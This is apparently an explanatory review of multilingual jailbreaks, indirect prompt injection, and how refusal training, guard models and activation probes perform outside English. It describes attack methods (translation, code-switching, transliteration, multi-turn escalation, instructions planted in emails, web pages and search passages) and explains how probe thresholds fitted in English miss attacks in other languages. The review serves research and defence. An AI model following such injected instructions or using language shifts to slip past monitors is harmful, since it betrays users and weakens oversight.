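# Prompt injection and internal safety monitors across languages

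## Attacks, safeguards and how each is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, read and write dozens of languages. Companies also use them as assistants that open email, search the web and act on what they find. Developers train the models to decline requests for harmful help and add software around them to detect attacks. Most of the data behind these safeguards is in English, but someone who writes to a model in Swahili, or whose assistant opens an email in Hindi, depends on the same safeguards. Researchers therefore need to measure how well they work in other languages.

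### Jailbreaks and injected instructions

A jailbreak is an attack by the user, who words a request so that the model gives harmful help it would normally refuse. In prompt injection, someone places instructions in a model's input to make it depart from its task, and the instructions may ask for something harmless. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls prompt injection direct when the user supplies the instructions and they compete with more trusted ones, such as those of the company running the application. An example is a customer persuading a shop's order-tracking assistant to write poetry. In indirect injection, a third party writes the instructions into material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the user is often the victim.

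A user who can't read Swahili might ask an AI assistant to summarise their email. One message, a bakery's order confirmation in Swahili, includes an instruction for any AI system reading it to finish by recommending the bakery's cakes. The user sees only an English summary that ends with the recommendation. This result is harmless, but the same mechanism can be used for worse purposes. NIST's examples include an email assistant that forwards private messages to an attacker.

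David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces prompt injection to language models' failure to separate instructions from data. A database engine keeps the two apart, so a careful programmer can guarantee that it never runs a customer's surname as a command. A language model takes in its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever be able to prevent prompt injection completely.

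Jailbreaks and prompt injections can overlap, since an attacker can put jailbreak wording inside a planted email. But the difference matters a good deal to anyone building a detector. A jailbreak contains a harmful request, however well disguised. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* that an injected instruction can steer an assistant "without appearing harmful". A detector of harmful content would miss the bakery's sentence, because nothing in it is harmful. To catch it, a detector has to recognize an instruction in text that should contain only information.

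### Three layers of protection

An input can meet up to three layers of protection. The first is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It is part of the model, so it applies to every input even if no other protection has been added. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, which gives it its languages and most of its knowledge. They then train it on examples of good answers and refusals, or ask people to compare pairs of answers and adjust the model towards the ones they preferred. This later stage needs large annotated datasets and a great deal of human judgement, which many languages lack, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026).

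A guard is a separate model or classifier that reads text or proposed actions and decides whether to block them. It can check the user's message, the model's answer, or a step such as sending an email. NIST recommends guards as an extra layer of defense but warns that attackers can fool them too, and that a guard may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors. For example, if developers trained both mostly on English examples, both would probably be weak in the same languages, and the guard would add less protection than it seems to.

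Probes are the remaining layer. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text, and it does not take the text itself as input. In a running system, the layers can operate in a different order from the one given here. A guard may screen a message before the model receives it, and a probe can produce its score after the model has processed the message but before it has written anything.

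NIST describes a family of attacks that exploit "mismatched generalization", using inputs that fall outside a model's safety training but within its capabilities. One of the listed examples is translating a request into a less common language. This implies that the risk should be greatest in languages that the model can use but in which its training included few refusals. A model with no ability in Swahili could not give harmful help in it, while a model equally capable in Swahili and English, with refusal training that covered both, should be about as safe in either.

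### Activations and the linear probe

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (32 in one of the models that Dong and colleagues study, 78 in another). Each layer uses earlier tokens to compute an adjustment to every vector, then adds it to that vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its values at a given layer are the activations that most probes use. Because each layer draws on earlier tokens, the vector at the last token of a message can carry information about the whole message.

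The standard detector is a linear probe. Write *h* for the activation vector. The probe has a list of weights *w*, one for each number in *h*, and a constant *b*, and computes a score:

z = w·h + b

The dot means multiplying each entry of *h* by its weight and adding up the results. For example, if *h* had three entries instead of thousands, with *h* = (2, −1, 3), *w* = (1, 0.5, 2) and *b* = −3.5, the score *z* would be 2 − 0.5 + 6 − 3.5 = 4. To find *w* and *b*, a researcher runs labelled examples through the model, such as harmful and harmless requests, records the activations, and adjusts the weights until the harmful requests tend to score high and the harmless ones low. The language model itself does not change. In use, the probe raises an alarm whenever *z* exceeds a threshold that somebody has to choose.

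Studies differ in which *h* they use. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) takes it from the final token of the prompt. Dong and colleagues take it from the position just before the assistant starts its reply. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which informed the probes Google now runs on its own model, scores every token, and the simplest version of its probe averages the scores. Averaging can dilute the signal from a single planted sentence among many ordinary ones, as in the bakery's email.

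Probes add little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. In a model with eight billion parameters and activations of 4,096 numbers, a probe needs about 4,096 multiplications per token scored, against roughly eight billion for the model itself. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every exchange with a second language model of similar ability can double the running cost. But only someone who runs the model can read its activations, so a company that rents a closed model over the internet cannot attach a probe to it.

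The formula has no term for language. A Swahili sentence and its English translation consist of different tokens and enter the model as different vectors. If later layers map the two to similar vectors, weights learned from English should give sensible scores for Swahili. Otherwise, the probe will still return a score, but it may mean very little.

### Attack success, detection and false alarms

Studies of refusal usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its goal. Some count every answer that is not a refusal as a success, which can be misleading outside English. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, Shen and colleagues (2024) found that models also follow instructions less reliably in languages with less data. A useless reply in Yoruba, for example, would count as a success even though it didn't help the attacker. Refusals can also be mislabelled.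 Aziz and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o-mini to label refusals and checked 600 of its labels by hand. It agreed with people 92.5% of the time, and its errors were more often answers wrongly labelled as refusals. They also counted refusals of harmless requests, a necessary check because a model that refused everything would otherwise look perfectly safe.

An indirect injection normally counts as successful if the assistant follows the planted instructions. A detector may have a different target, as in the work of Dong and colleagues, who label a moment in an assistant's work as positive if the latest material it received contains an injected instruction, whether or not the assistant obeyed. A detector can therefore identify these moments accurately while the attack success rate stays high, if nothing acts on its warnings.

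Guards and probes both sort inputs into alarms and non-alarms, and two rates describe how well. The detection rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that do. Take ten invented English messages. Five harmful ones have probe scores of 9, 8, 7, 6 and 4, and five harmless ones have scores of 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0. With the threshold at 3.5, all five harmful messages raise an alarm, and so does one harmless message: a detection rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 5.5 removes the false alarm and loses one of the harmful messages. (Some papers fold the outcome into a single figure, F1, which is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that were correct. At the lower threshold it is 0.91.)

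A monitor with a false-positive rate of 20% would be unusable in practice, and even 1% is high. At 1%, a service that handles a million harmless messages a day would raise 10,000 false alarms, probably far more than the number of real attacks. Kramár and colleagues choose their threshold on a separate validation set by minimising a weighted mix of missed attacks and false alarms.

AUROC, the most common figure in the probe literature, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random positive above a random negative; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ten English messages give 25 pairs of one harmful and one harmless message. The harmful message scores higher in every pair except the one where it scores 4 and the harmless message scores 5, so the AUROC is 24/25, or 0.96.

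Suppose the same messages are sent in two other languages, and the model's activations lower every score by 4 in one language and raise it by 4 in the other. The threshold stays at 3.5.

| Messages | Harmful scores | Harmless scores | AUROC | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9, 8, 7, 6, 4 | 5, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.96 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Scores 4 lower | 5, 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1, −1, −2, −3, −4 | 0.96 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
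| Scores 4 higher | 13, 12, 11, 10, 8 | 9, 7, 6, 5, 4 | 0.96 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

AUROC is unchanged because it depends only on the ranking within each language, which has stayed the same. Yet the detector in use has gone from adequate to missing most attacks in one language and flagging everything in the other. A high AUROC in Swahili therefore means that some threshold would work for Swahili, but not necessarily the one chosen on English data. This is a practical concern because Aziz and colleagues observed a downward shift of this kind for harmful prompts in low-resource languages.

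AUROC also depends on which harmless examples go into the test. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) reports that an English-trained harmfulness probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, had a Swahili AUROC of 0.991 with easy harmless examples. This fell to 0.786 with hard negatives, which are harmless examples worded much like harmful ones. The English AUROC fell by only 0.003, so testing only in English would not have shown that the easy examples overstated the probe's performance in Swahili.

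### High-, mid- and low-resource languages

Researchers have more than one way of grouping languages by how much training text is available. In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted the world's languages into six classes, numbered 0 to 5, by how much unlabelled and labelled data each has. They measured unlabelled text by Wikipedia pages, and labelled data by the number of datasets annotated by people for some task in two large catalogues. Class 5 has seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese. Class 0 has 2,191, about 88% of the total, with almost no data of either kind.

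The other common measure is a language's share of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use for training. Aziz and colleagues call a language high-resource above 1% of the archive, mid-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. They use this share as a stand-in because developers seldom publish the language mix of their training data.

The schemes match only roughly. Joshi and colleagues put Russian and Korean in class 4, but Aziz and colleagues place Russian in the high tier and Korean in the middle one. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), the source of MultiJail, a widely used set of translated harmful requests, classes Bengali as low-resource, though Joshi and colleagues put it in class 3, two steps from the top. Hindi is mid-resource for Aziz and colleagues, while Lemofouet and colleagues discuss work on Hindi among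 methods for low-resource languages. Most safety studies put Swahili in the bottom tier, but Joshi and colleagues put it in class 2, above about 97% of the world's languages. "Low-resource" in this literature therefore tends to mean the languages with the least data among those tested, and there is hardly any evidence for the thousands with even less. Results for a tier also depend on which languages a study put into it, so results for named languages are safer to compare.

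English is far ahead on all of these measures. It made up 46.3% of Common Crawl in 2021, followed by Russian at 6.0%, according to *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025). W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), which counts websites instead of pages, put English at 49.5% in August 2026. Safety data are even more skewed toward English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets, or 78.5%, were in English only. Shares of pages and shares of datasets are not strictly comparable, but the difference is consistent with NIST's description of models that get a fair amount of non-English text in pretraining and much less in refusal training.

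When a harmful request or the bakery's planted sentence is in a language other than English, the model may no longer refuse it and a guard may no longer detect it. Whether a probe still works is a narrower question and easier to test. Its weights and threshold were fitted to English activations, so the test is whether those weights still separate attacks from ordinary text in another language, and whether attacks still trigger an alarm at the same threshold.

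## Harmful requests in translation, mixed languages and other scripts

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt coined the term "mismatched generalization", which NIST later adopted. The mismatch arises across languages because pretraining, the first stage of training, covers many more languages than refusal training does. A model may learn enough Swahili to give harmful help before it treats Swahili requests enough like English ones for its refusals to carry over. It can therefore become less safe in a language as it gets better at it.

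In 2023, even the best models were much less reliable at refusing harmful requests in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Marx and Dunaiski, summarizing the results in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (2026), report that translation into low-resource languages worked about as often as far more complex jailbreaks, though it required only a translation program. They also report that requests in other high-resource languages triggered the safeguards about as often as English ones. The MultiJail study, also from 2023, found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave harmful answers roughly three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

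Results since then vary a good deal with the model, the language and, perhaps most of all, what each study counts as a success.

### Four ways of rewriting a request

Translation is only one way to change the surface of a request. People who speak several languages often mix them in a sentence, and many type Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, tested such variations as attacks on three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B. They started from 385 harmful English requests and gave each a harmless twin with the same structure. They then rewrote every request in four ways across 18 languages:

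- **Translation** puts the whole request into the other language.
- **Code-switching** translates only the words that distinguish the harmful request from its harmless twin. The rest stays in English.
- **Transliteration** translates the request and then changes its script. The Russian word for bread, хлеб, would become *khleb*, while French goes into Cyrillic.
- **Round-trip translation** goes into the other language, back to English and out again, so the wording drifts while the meaning stays roughly the same.

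The study sorts its languages into four tiers by how much training data they have. English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French are in the top tier. Arabic, Russian, Korean and Japanese come next, then Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, and finally Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese.

Under plain translation, the average attack success rate against Llama rose from about 8% in the top tier to over 70% across the lower two tiers. In the lowest tier it was nearly 80%, compared with about 55% for Qwen and 35% for Aya. Success rates could also vary widely within a tier. Hindi and Swahili are both in the third tier, but translation into Hindi succeeded 15% of the time on Llama, while translation into Swahili succeeded 96% of the time on Qwen and 95% on Aya.

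Ifebi and colleagues also classified each combination of language and rewriting method by whether the model mostly refused or mostly complied. The share of combinations with mostly refusals fell sharply between the second and third tiers:

| Model | Top tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 75% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 88% | 50% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 75% | 75% | 31% |

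The drop appears in all three models, but the evidence covers few languages. The third tier has 16 combinations of four languages and four methods, so 31% is five combinations. Swahili alone accounts for a quarter of the tier. The figures for Aya in the lowest tier are also hard to reconcile, because the study reports 95% compliance there despite the average of about 35% under translation.

Round-trip translation usually did somewhat better than plain translation, with the largest differences in the middle tiers. It raised the rate from 15% to 48% for Hindi on Llama, and from 14% to 51% for Korean on Aya. A model that refuses one translation of a request may therefore answer another with nearly the same meaning, and a test that uses a single translation can miss this.

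The success rate of transliterated requests was more closely related to a language's script than to its resource level. Requests in romanized Korean succeeded 98% of the time on Aya and 99% on Llama. On Llama, romanized Hindi reached 99% and romanized Chinese 97%, even though Chinese is in the top resource tier, where plain translation mostly failed. The models' training data presumably contains far less Korean or Chinese in Latin letters than in the usual scripts, and their refusal training even less. The models may also have trouble reading romanized text. The study's romanized Chinese omits tone marks, so many different words share a spelling. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a guide for developers using its current models, still recommends native scripts over transliteration for the best results.

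For some languages that already use the Latin alphabet, the transliteration rate was zero. This looks more like an error in converting or scoring the text than further evidence that script is what matters, which is how Ifebi and colleagues interpret it. Scottish Gaelic is already written in Latin letters, so transliteration should change very little, yet Qwen's rate for it was 90% under translation and 0% under transliteration. Russian is another exception, since romanizing it left Qwen's rate below the English baseline. The high rates for Korean, Hindi and Chinese are therefore better evidence than the zeros.

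Code-switching worked at moderate to high rates in every tier. In the lowest tier, it succeeded on Llama 82% of the time with Yoruba, 85% with Zulu and 46% with Guaraní. On Aya, the rates were 62%, 62% and 42%. Larger models of the time were also vulnerable to mixed languages. Marx and Dunaiski cite a 2024 experiment by Song and colleagues, who mixed several languages within each request and got harmful responses from GPT-4 40.34% of the time and from GPT-3.5 67.23% of the time.

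Ifebi and colleagues suggest that mixed text disrupts a model's identification of the language, though they did not test this by intervening on the model. Part of the result could have a simpler explanation. Their method translates only the harmful words, so for a model that hasn't learned those words in Yoruba, the prompt is effectively a harmless English sentence with a gap in it. The model may answer that sentence, and they would count the answer as a successful attack.

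### When a model neither refuses nor helps

The same problem affects the rates for plain translation. In *Minionese*, an attack succeeds if WildGuard, a classifier that detects refusals, does not label the answer a refusal. The study discarded answers that were very short, garbled or in an unexpected language, but a fluent answer to a misunderstood question would pass all these checks.

Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate for translated Yoruba requests was 100%. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model in Yoruba, and it again refused nothing. But the native speakers who judged its answers found only 11% of them harmful, and judged that the model had understood just 8% of the prompts. Both studies found that the model almost never refuses in Yoruba, but only the second checked whether its answers would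 be useful to an attacker. The studies used different prompts, so their figures aren't strictly comparable.

Anyanwu and colleagues wrote or adapted 400 harmful prompts covering hate speech, dangerous instructions, political manipulation and ethnic or other stereotypes, many of them specific to Nigeria. They translated the prompts into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin and sent all three versions to six models. Two native speakers per language scored a sample of the answers, judging harm and comprehension separately. The results for English and Yoruba were:

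| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Yoruba | Harmful, English | Harmful, Yoruba | Understood, English | Understood, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% | 55% | 13% | 6% | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 47% | 1% | 18% | 41% | 50% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 0% | 16% | 31% | 74% | 31% |
| Qwen3 32B | 34% | 1% | 13% | 1% | 99% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 0% | 34% | 11% | 82% | 8% |
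| Aya 101 | 5% | 0% | 60% | 25% | 68% | 28% |

Qwen3 32B had the lowest rate of harmful answers in Yoruba of these models, but also one of the lowest refusal rates. Neither result is a good measure of its safety, because it understood only 8% of the prompts. GPT-4o Mini shows more clearly that refusal training can fail to carry over. It understood most of the Yoruba prompts, almost never refused them, and gave harmful answers more than twice as often as in English. Its comprehension score in English is oddly low, but the annotators may have marked many refusals as not understood. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood nearly everything in both languages and still refused most of the Yoruba prompts.

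The results in Nigerian Pidgin, which shares much of its vocabulary with English, fit the idea that partial transfer is risky. Qwen3 32B understood 87% of the Pidgin prompts, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 13% in English to 28% in Pidgin. Llama 3.3 70B refused almost as often in Pidgin (36%) as in English (38%), but its rate of harmful answers nearly doubled, from 16% to 31%. The change was in the answers it gave when it did not refuse, so measuring only refusals would not have shown it.

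Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, measured comprehension more directly by asking models to summarize in English the goal of harmful requests. Four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered the goal of 99.2% of the English requests. In Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, the rate ranged from 10.0% to 48.4%.

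In the main experiment, a user sent a request with the address of a web page containing harmful material, and the model could fetch the page before answering. When the small models fetched the page, 64.3% of their answers to English requests were harmful, compared with 52.7% in the four lower-resource languages. The estimated share of refusals stayed near 25%, while the share of answers that failed to do the task rose from 8.2% to 22.0%, so the lower rate of harmful answers does not seem to reflect better safety.

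Nawal and colleagues then separated the requests that a model had understood in the other language from those it had not, leaving out requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Where the model had understood, 71.0% of answers were harmful, about the same as for the English versions of those requests (67.9%). Where it had not, 53.7% were harmful, down from 63.8% for the English versions, so the apparent improvement came from the model failing to understand the requests. The rate was still high for these requests, probably because the fetched page was in English and the model could pass on what it found there. An automated process sorted the answers into refusals and failures without human checks, so those shares are less certain than the comprehension scores.

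A model that doesn't understand a harmful request can look dangerous in a study that counts every answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, and safe in one that counts only harmful answers. Aziz and colleagues found that models often answered both harmful and harmless requests in low-resource languages, but only a separate measure of comprehension can show whether such answers address the question.

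Refusals are also easy to miss outside English. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026), a benchmark for West African languages, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. But the benchmark's detector searched for English phrases such as "I cannot", so it would usually count a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance. The English prompts were also blunt, while those in the other languages presented the same aims as history, fiction or folklore. Because of these problems, and because there were only 14 prompts per language, the study can't show how much of the drop was due to language. The order of the languages is still plausible, since Igala has the fewest speakers and the least text online.

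In *AfriGuard* (2026), an existing detector found few refusals of unsafe prompts in most of the ten African languages covered. A detector built for the project found more, partly, it seems, because it could read long answers without cutting them off. The existing detector also found more refusals when the prompts were in English, so there may well be a real gap between English and the African languages, but its measured size depends on the detector.

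### Single requests to commercial models

Translation alone has become a weak attack on the commercial models that researchers have tested with single requests. Marx and Dunaiski used Google Translate to put MultiJail requests into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. To avoid testing bad translations, they translated each one back into English and kept only the 47 requests whose meaning was best preserved. They sent these to seven models from five companies, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and read the answers themselves instead of relying on a refusal detector.

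Only DeepSeek gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, at 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model's lowest rate was in English, but the differences between languages could be due to chance (p = 0.089). The rate of irrelevant or nonsensical answers differed more clearly between languages. The study used 47 requests, so it could have missed a modest gap in safety, though probably not one as wide as those of 2023.

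Marx and Dunaiski contrast their results with the 83.49% harmful response rate that the MultiJail study reported for Swahili on GPT-3.5. This comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because a rate that high appears to come from the part of that study that added a jailbreak instruction to each translated request, which is a stronger attack than translation alone.

For more recent models, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for single harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The model's answers were harmless 94.67% of the time without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a company adds before the user's message) and 99.53% of the time with the one used on Anthropic's website. It refused 0% of harmless requests without the system prompt and 0.34% with it. Both tests left out the extra safeguards that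 Anthropic applies to the running service, so they mostly measure the model's own behavior.

These rates pool all seven languages. If each language supplied a seventh of the requests, a model could fail 37% of the time in one language, never fail in the other six, and still reach 94.67%. That is unlikely here, because *Section 8*, an online summary of the card for the earlier model Claude Mythos Preview, mentions only minimal differences between the same languages. The choice of languages is a bigger limitation. All seven have a great deal of text online, so good results in them are weak evidence about languages with less, such as Yoruba or Zulu.

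A developer could also get low rates of harm by making a model overcautious in less familiar languages. *HealMed* (2026), which put harmless medical questions to four commercial models in nine languages, shows little sign of this. GPT-4o refused 2.0% of the questions in Zulu, or eight out of 400, and 0.44% overall. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

### Conversations over several turns

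An attacker can also approach a harmful goal gradually, through messages that each look fairly innocent. Marx and Dunaiski tested this with 55 conversations from an existing collection, replaying the user's messages in order regardless of the model's answers. Harmful response rates were far higher than for single requests. In English, they ranged from 52.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 83.6% for GPT-4o-mini. Rates in Afrikaans were nearly as high, at 60.0% to 78.2%, and those in Swahili ranged from 41.8% to 70.9%. Xhosa and Zulu had the lowest rates and the most answers that were irrelevant or garbled.

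English, the language with the most safety training, had the highest rates of harm overall. This is less surprising given that the collection consists of conversations that had already worked as jailbreaks. The English versions used the original wording, and machine translation could only preserve or weaken whatever had made it effective.

Marx and Dunaiski blame poor translation for the lower harmful response rates in Xhosa and Zulu. To test this, they had native speakers correct the opening message and then continue the conversation with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok. The average rate rose from 45.71% to 58.02% in Xhosa, from 49.09% to 61.74% in Zulu and from 69.35% to 89.39% in Afrikaans. It barely changed in Swahili, which had only one translator.

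Better translation probably helped, but the experiment can't show by how much, because the native speakers also adapted their messages to the model's answers, which the automated system did not do. English speakers who did the same raised the success rate from 72.73% to 88.05%, with no translation to correct. This 15-point gain is larger than the gains in Xhosa and Zulu, so adapting to the model could explain all of the improvement in those two languages. Individual skill also mattered, with success rates among the Zulu speakers ranging from about 29% to 79%.

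### Agents that use tools

An agent is a model that can use tools, for example to search the web or send messages. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could get agents to carry out harmful tasks more easily in languages other than English. Its automated attacker divided each task into steps and pursued them over several turns, with up to ten different plans per task. The agents ran on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash or the open model Qwen3-Next, and the attacker wrote in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu or Telugu.

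Other languages did not consistently make the attacks more successful. The study reports this as a hazard ratio, which is the chance that the next plan succeeds after all earlier ones have failed, relative to the same chance in English. A value above 1 means the agent is easier to jailbreak in that language. GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference from English, because every language's 95% confidence interval included 1. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to jailbreak in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, with an interval of 1.18 to 2.08 for Urdu. Qwen3-Next was harder to jailbreak in Hindi and Telugu, with an interval of 0.44 to 0.74 for Telugu.

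The amount of training text can't be the whole explanation, since French was among the weaker languages for Gemini and Telugu among the stronger ones for Qwen3-Next. Qwen3-Next's result may partly reflect an inability to complete the harmful tasks. According to Talokar and colleagues, it often called the right tools in Hindi and Telugu but did not produce what the attacker wanted. The models scored about equally well across languages on harmless tasks, but that score depends largely on tool calls and might miss the same weakness. The attacker also ran on Qwen3-Next, so its messages may have been less persuasive in some languages.

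Nawal and colleagues found a much clearer effect. In their experiment, a model could refuse a harmful request either by declining to fetch the web page or by fetching it and then declining to help. The language of the request varied, but the page was always in English. The table gives the average percentage of harmful requests for which the models fetched the page, and the percentage of those fetches that led to a harmful answer. "Lower-resource" means Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

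| Models | Measure | English | Chinese and Hindi | Lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four open, 3–14B | Page fetched | 61.7% | 75.6% | 92.1% |
| Four open, 3–14B | Answer harmful | 64.3% | 58.4% | 52.7% |
| Two open, 27–31B | Page fetched | 33.1% | 41.0% | 39.9% |
| Two open, 27–31B | Answer harmful | 56.0% | 64.2% | 62.8% |
| Four closed | Page fetched | 39.1% | 43.7% | 70.9% |
| Four closed | Answer harmful | 46.5% | 67.2% | 60.7% |

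The closed models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1, all from 2025. They became more likely both to fetch the page and to give a harmful answer afterwards. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the most between English and Igbo. In English, it fetched the page for 21.3% of the harmful requests and gave harmful answers in 44.4% of those cases, or roughly one request in ten overall. In Igbo, the figures were 77.4% and 79.9%, or about six in ten overall.

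The closed models fetched the page for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but the rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. The rise is therefore not simply a result of the models using the tool more readily in Igbo. Bad translation is also an unlikely cause, because most of the increase across all ten models remained when Nawal and colleagues kept only the Igbo requests that passed their strictest check for preserved meaning.

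The language of the answer had a separate effect. With the request in English and the page in Chinese or Hindi, requiring the closed models to answer in the page's language raised the rate of harmful answers by 12.3 percentage points compared with requiring English. For pages in Igbo and Swahili, the rate did not clearly change on average. Translating only the page did not consistently increase harm, perhaps because the models still nearly always answered in English.

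These results seem to conflict with those of Talokar and colleagues, but the experiments differ in several ways that could matter. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash are newer than any of the closed models in the web-page experiment. Urdu and Telugu have far more text online than Igbo or Haitian Creole. A persistent attacker with ten plans may also overcome an agent's refusals in English, leaving less room for another language to weaken them further. And in the web-page experiment the model only has to pass on harmful material that someone else has written, which takes less language skill than carrying out a task over many steps.

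Poor comprehension protected the closed models much less than the small ones. The closed models and the two mid-sized open models identified the goals of 60.1% to 94.7% of requests in the lower-resource languages. More recent models understand still more. Anthropic reports that on a general-knowledge test in Yoruba, Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 87.0% of its English score and Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 98.5%. If a model that understands Yoruba this well fails to refuse a harmful request, an attacker is much more likely to be able to use its answer.

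## Injected instructions in other languages

Refusal training offers little protection against an injected instruction that is harmless in itself, like the one in the bakery's email. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a Google DeepMind report, that even a perfectly safe model could follow an attacker's instructions, because it would treat them as legitimate.

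Translating an injected instruction can make it weaker or stronger. The bakery's sentence works only if the model understands it and treats it as a command rather than as part of the email. A model with poor Swahili may not understand it, in which case the attack fails (and the user's summary is probably bad too). But any training the model has had in ignoring commands inside emails was probably mostly in English, so a model with good Swahili could be easier to fool in Swahili than in English.

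Shi and colleagues found that models better at following instructions are sometimes easier to attack, and they warn against mistaking a lack of ability for security. If a model resists Swahili injections only because its Swahili is poor, that protection should disappear as its Swahili improves.

### Three combinations of languages

Studies of prompt injection in several languages do not all test the same thing, because the injected instruction can be in a different language from the document around it. An attacker could put a Swahili instruction in an English email, an English instruction in a Swahili email, or a Swahili instruction in a Swahili email.

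An injected Swahili instruction in an English email works only if the model follows instructions in Swahili, and the change of language might make it look suspicious. An English instruction in a Swahili email is in the language the model handles best, so the model's weakness in Swahili doesn't protect it. When both are in Swahili, the instruction doesn't stand out, and the model needs Swahili both to do the user's task and to follow the injected instruction. The user's language can also vary.

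There is little evidence on any of these combinations. Most research on prompt injection, including recent work such as INFUSE (October 2026), uses only English. The few multilingual studies use different models, attacks and definitions of success, and none of those described here compares all three combinations on the same model. They mostly translate attacks written in English, and none searches for the wording that works best in each language, as a determined attacker might.

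### Non-English instructions in English documents

Shi and colleagues ran a small test on Gemini 2.0 without added defenses. An automated search had produced English instructions that could make the model send a user's passport number to an attacker. The team translated these instructions into German, Spanish, French and Chinese and measured how often each version worked. Translation lowered the success rate for 74% of the instructions, especially those that had worked best in English. Some of the weaker ones worked more often after translation, most of all in Chinese.

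This pattern could appear even if Gemini were equally ready to follow instructions in all five languages. The search had selected wordings that happened to work in English, and a translation may lose whatever made them effective. Translation also can't raise the success rate much for an instruction that nearly always works, or lower it much for one that rarely does. The four other languages all have a great deal of text online, so the test can't show what happens in a language the model handles poorly.

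Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of languages in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*. They studied AI judges, which rate how relevant a passage is to a search query and can replace human raters in tests of search engines. They planted instructions in the passages to inflate the ratings. The table gives the share of judgments in which the AI rated a passage more relevant than people had.

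| Language of the instruction | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 22% | 26% |
| English | 69% | 54% |
| Russian | 38% | 62% |
| Vietnamese | 28% | 54% |
| Hebrew | 28% | 51% |
| Arabic | 25% | 50% |
| Thai | 22% | 43% |
| Irish | 21% | 31% |
| Swahili | 18% | 35% |

Irish and Swahili instructions had the least effect on both models, as one would expect if a poor command of a language weakens the attack. But the choice of model matters about as much as the language. Arabic instructions hardly affected GPT-OSS-20B but nearly doubled the rate of inflated ratings from Qwen3-32B, and Russian worked better than English on Qwen3-32B. (Elsewhere the study gives slightly lower rates without an instruction, 19% and 23%, which would not change the order of the languages.)

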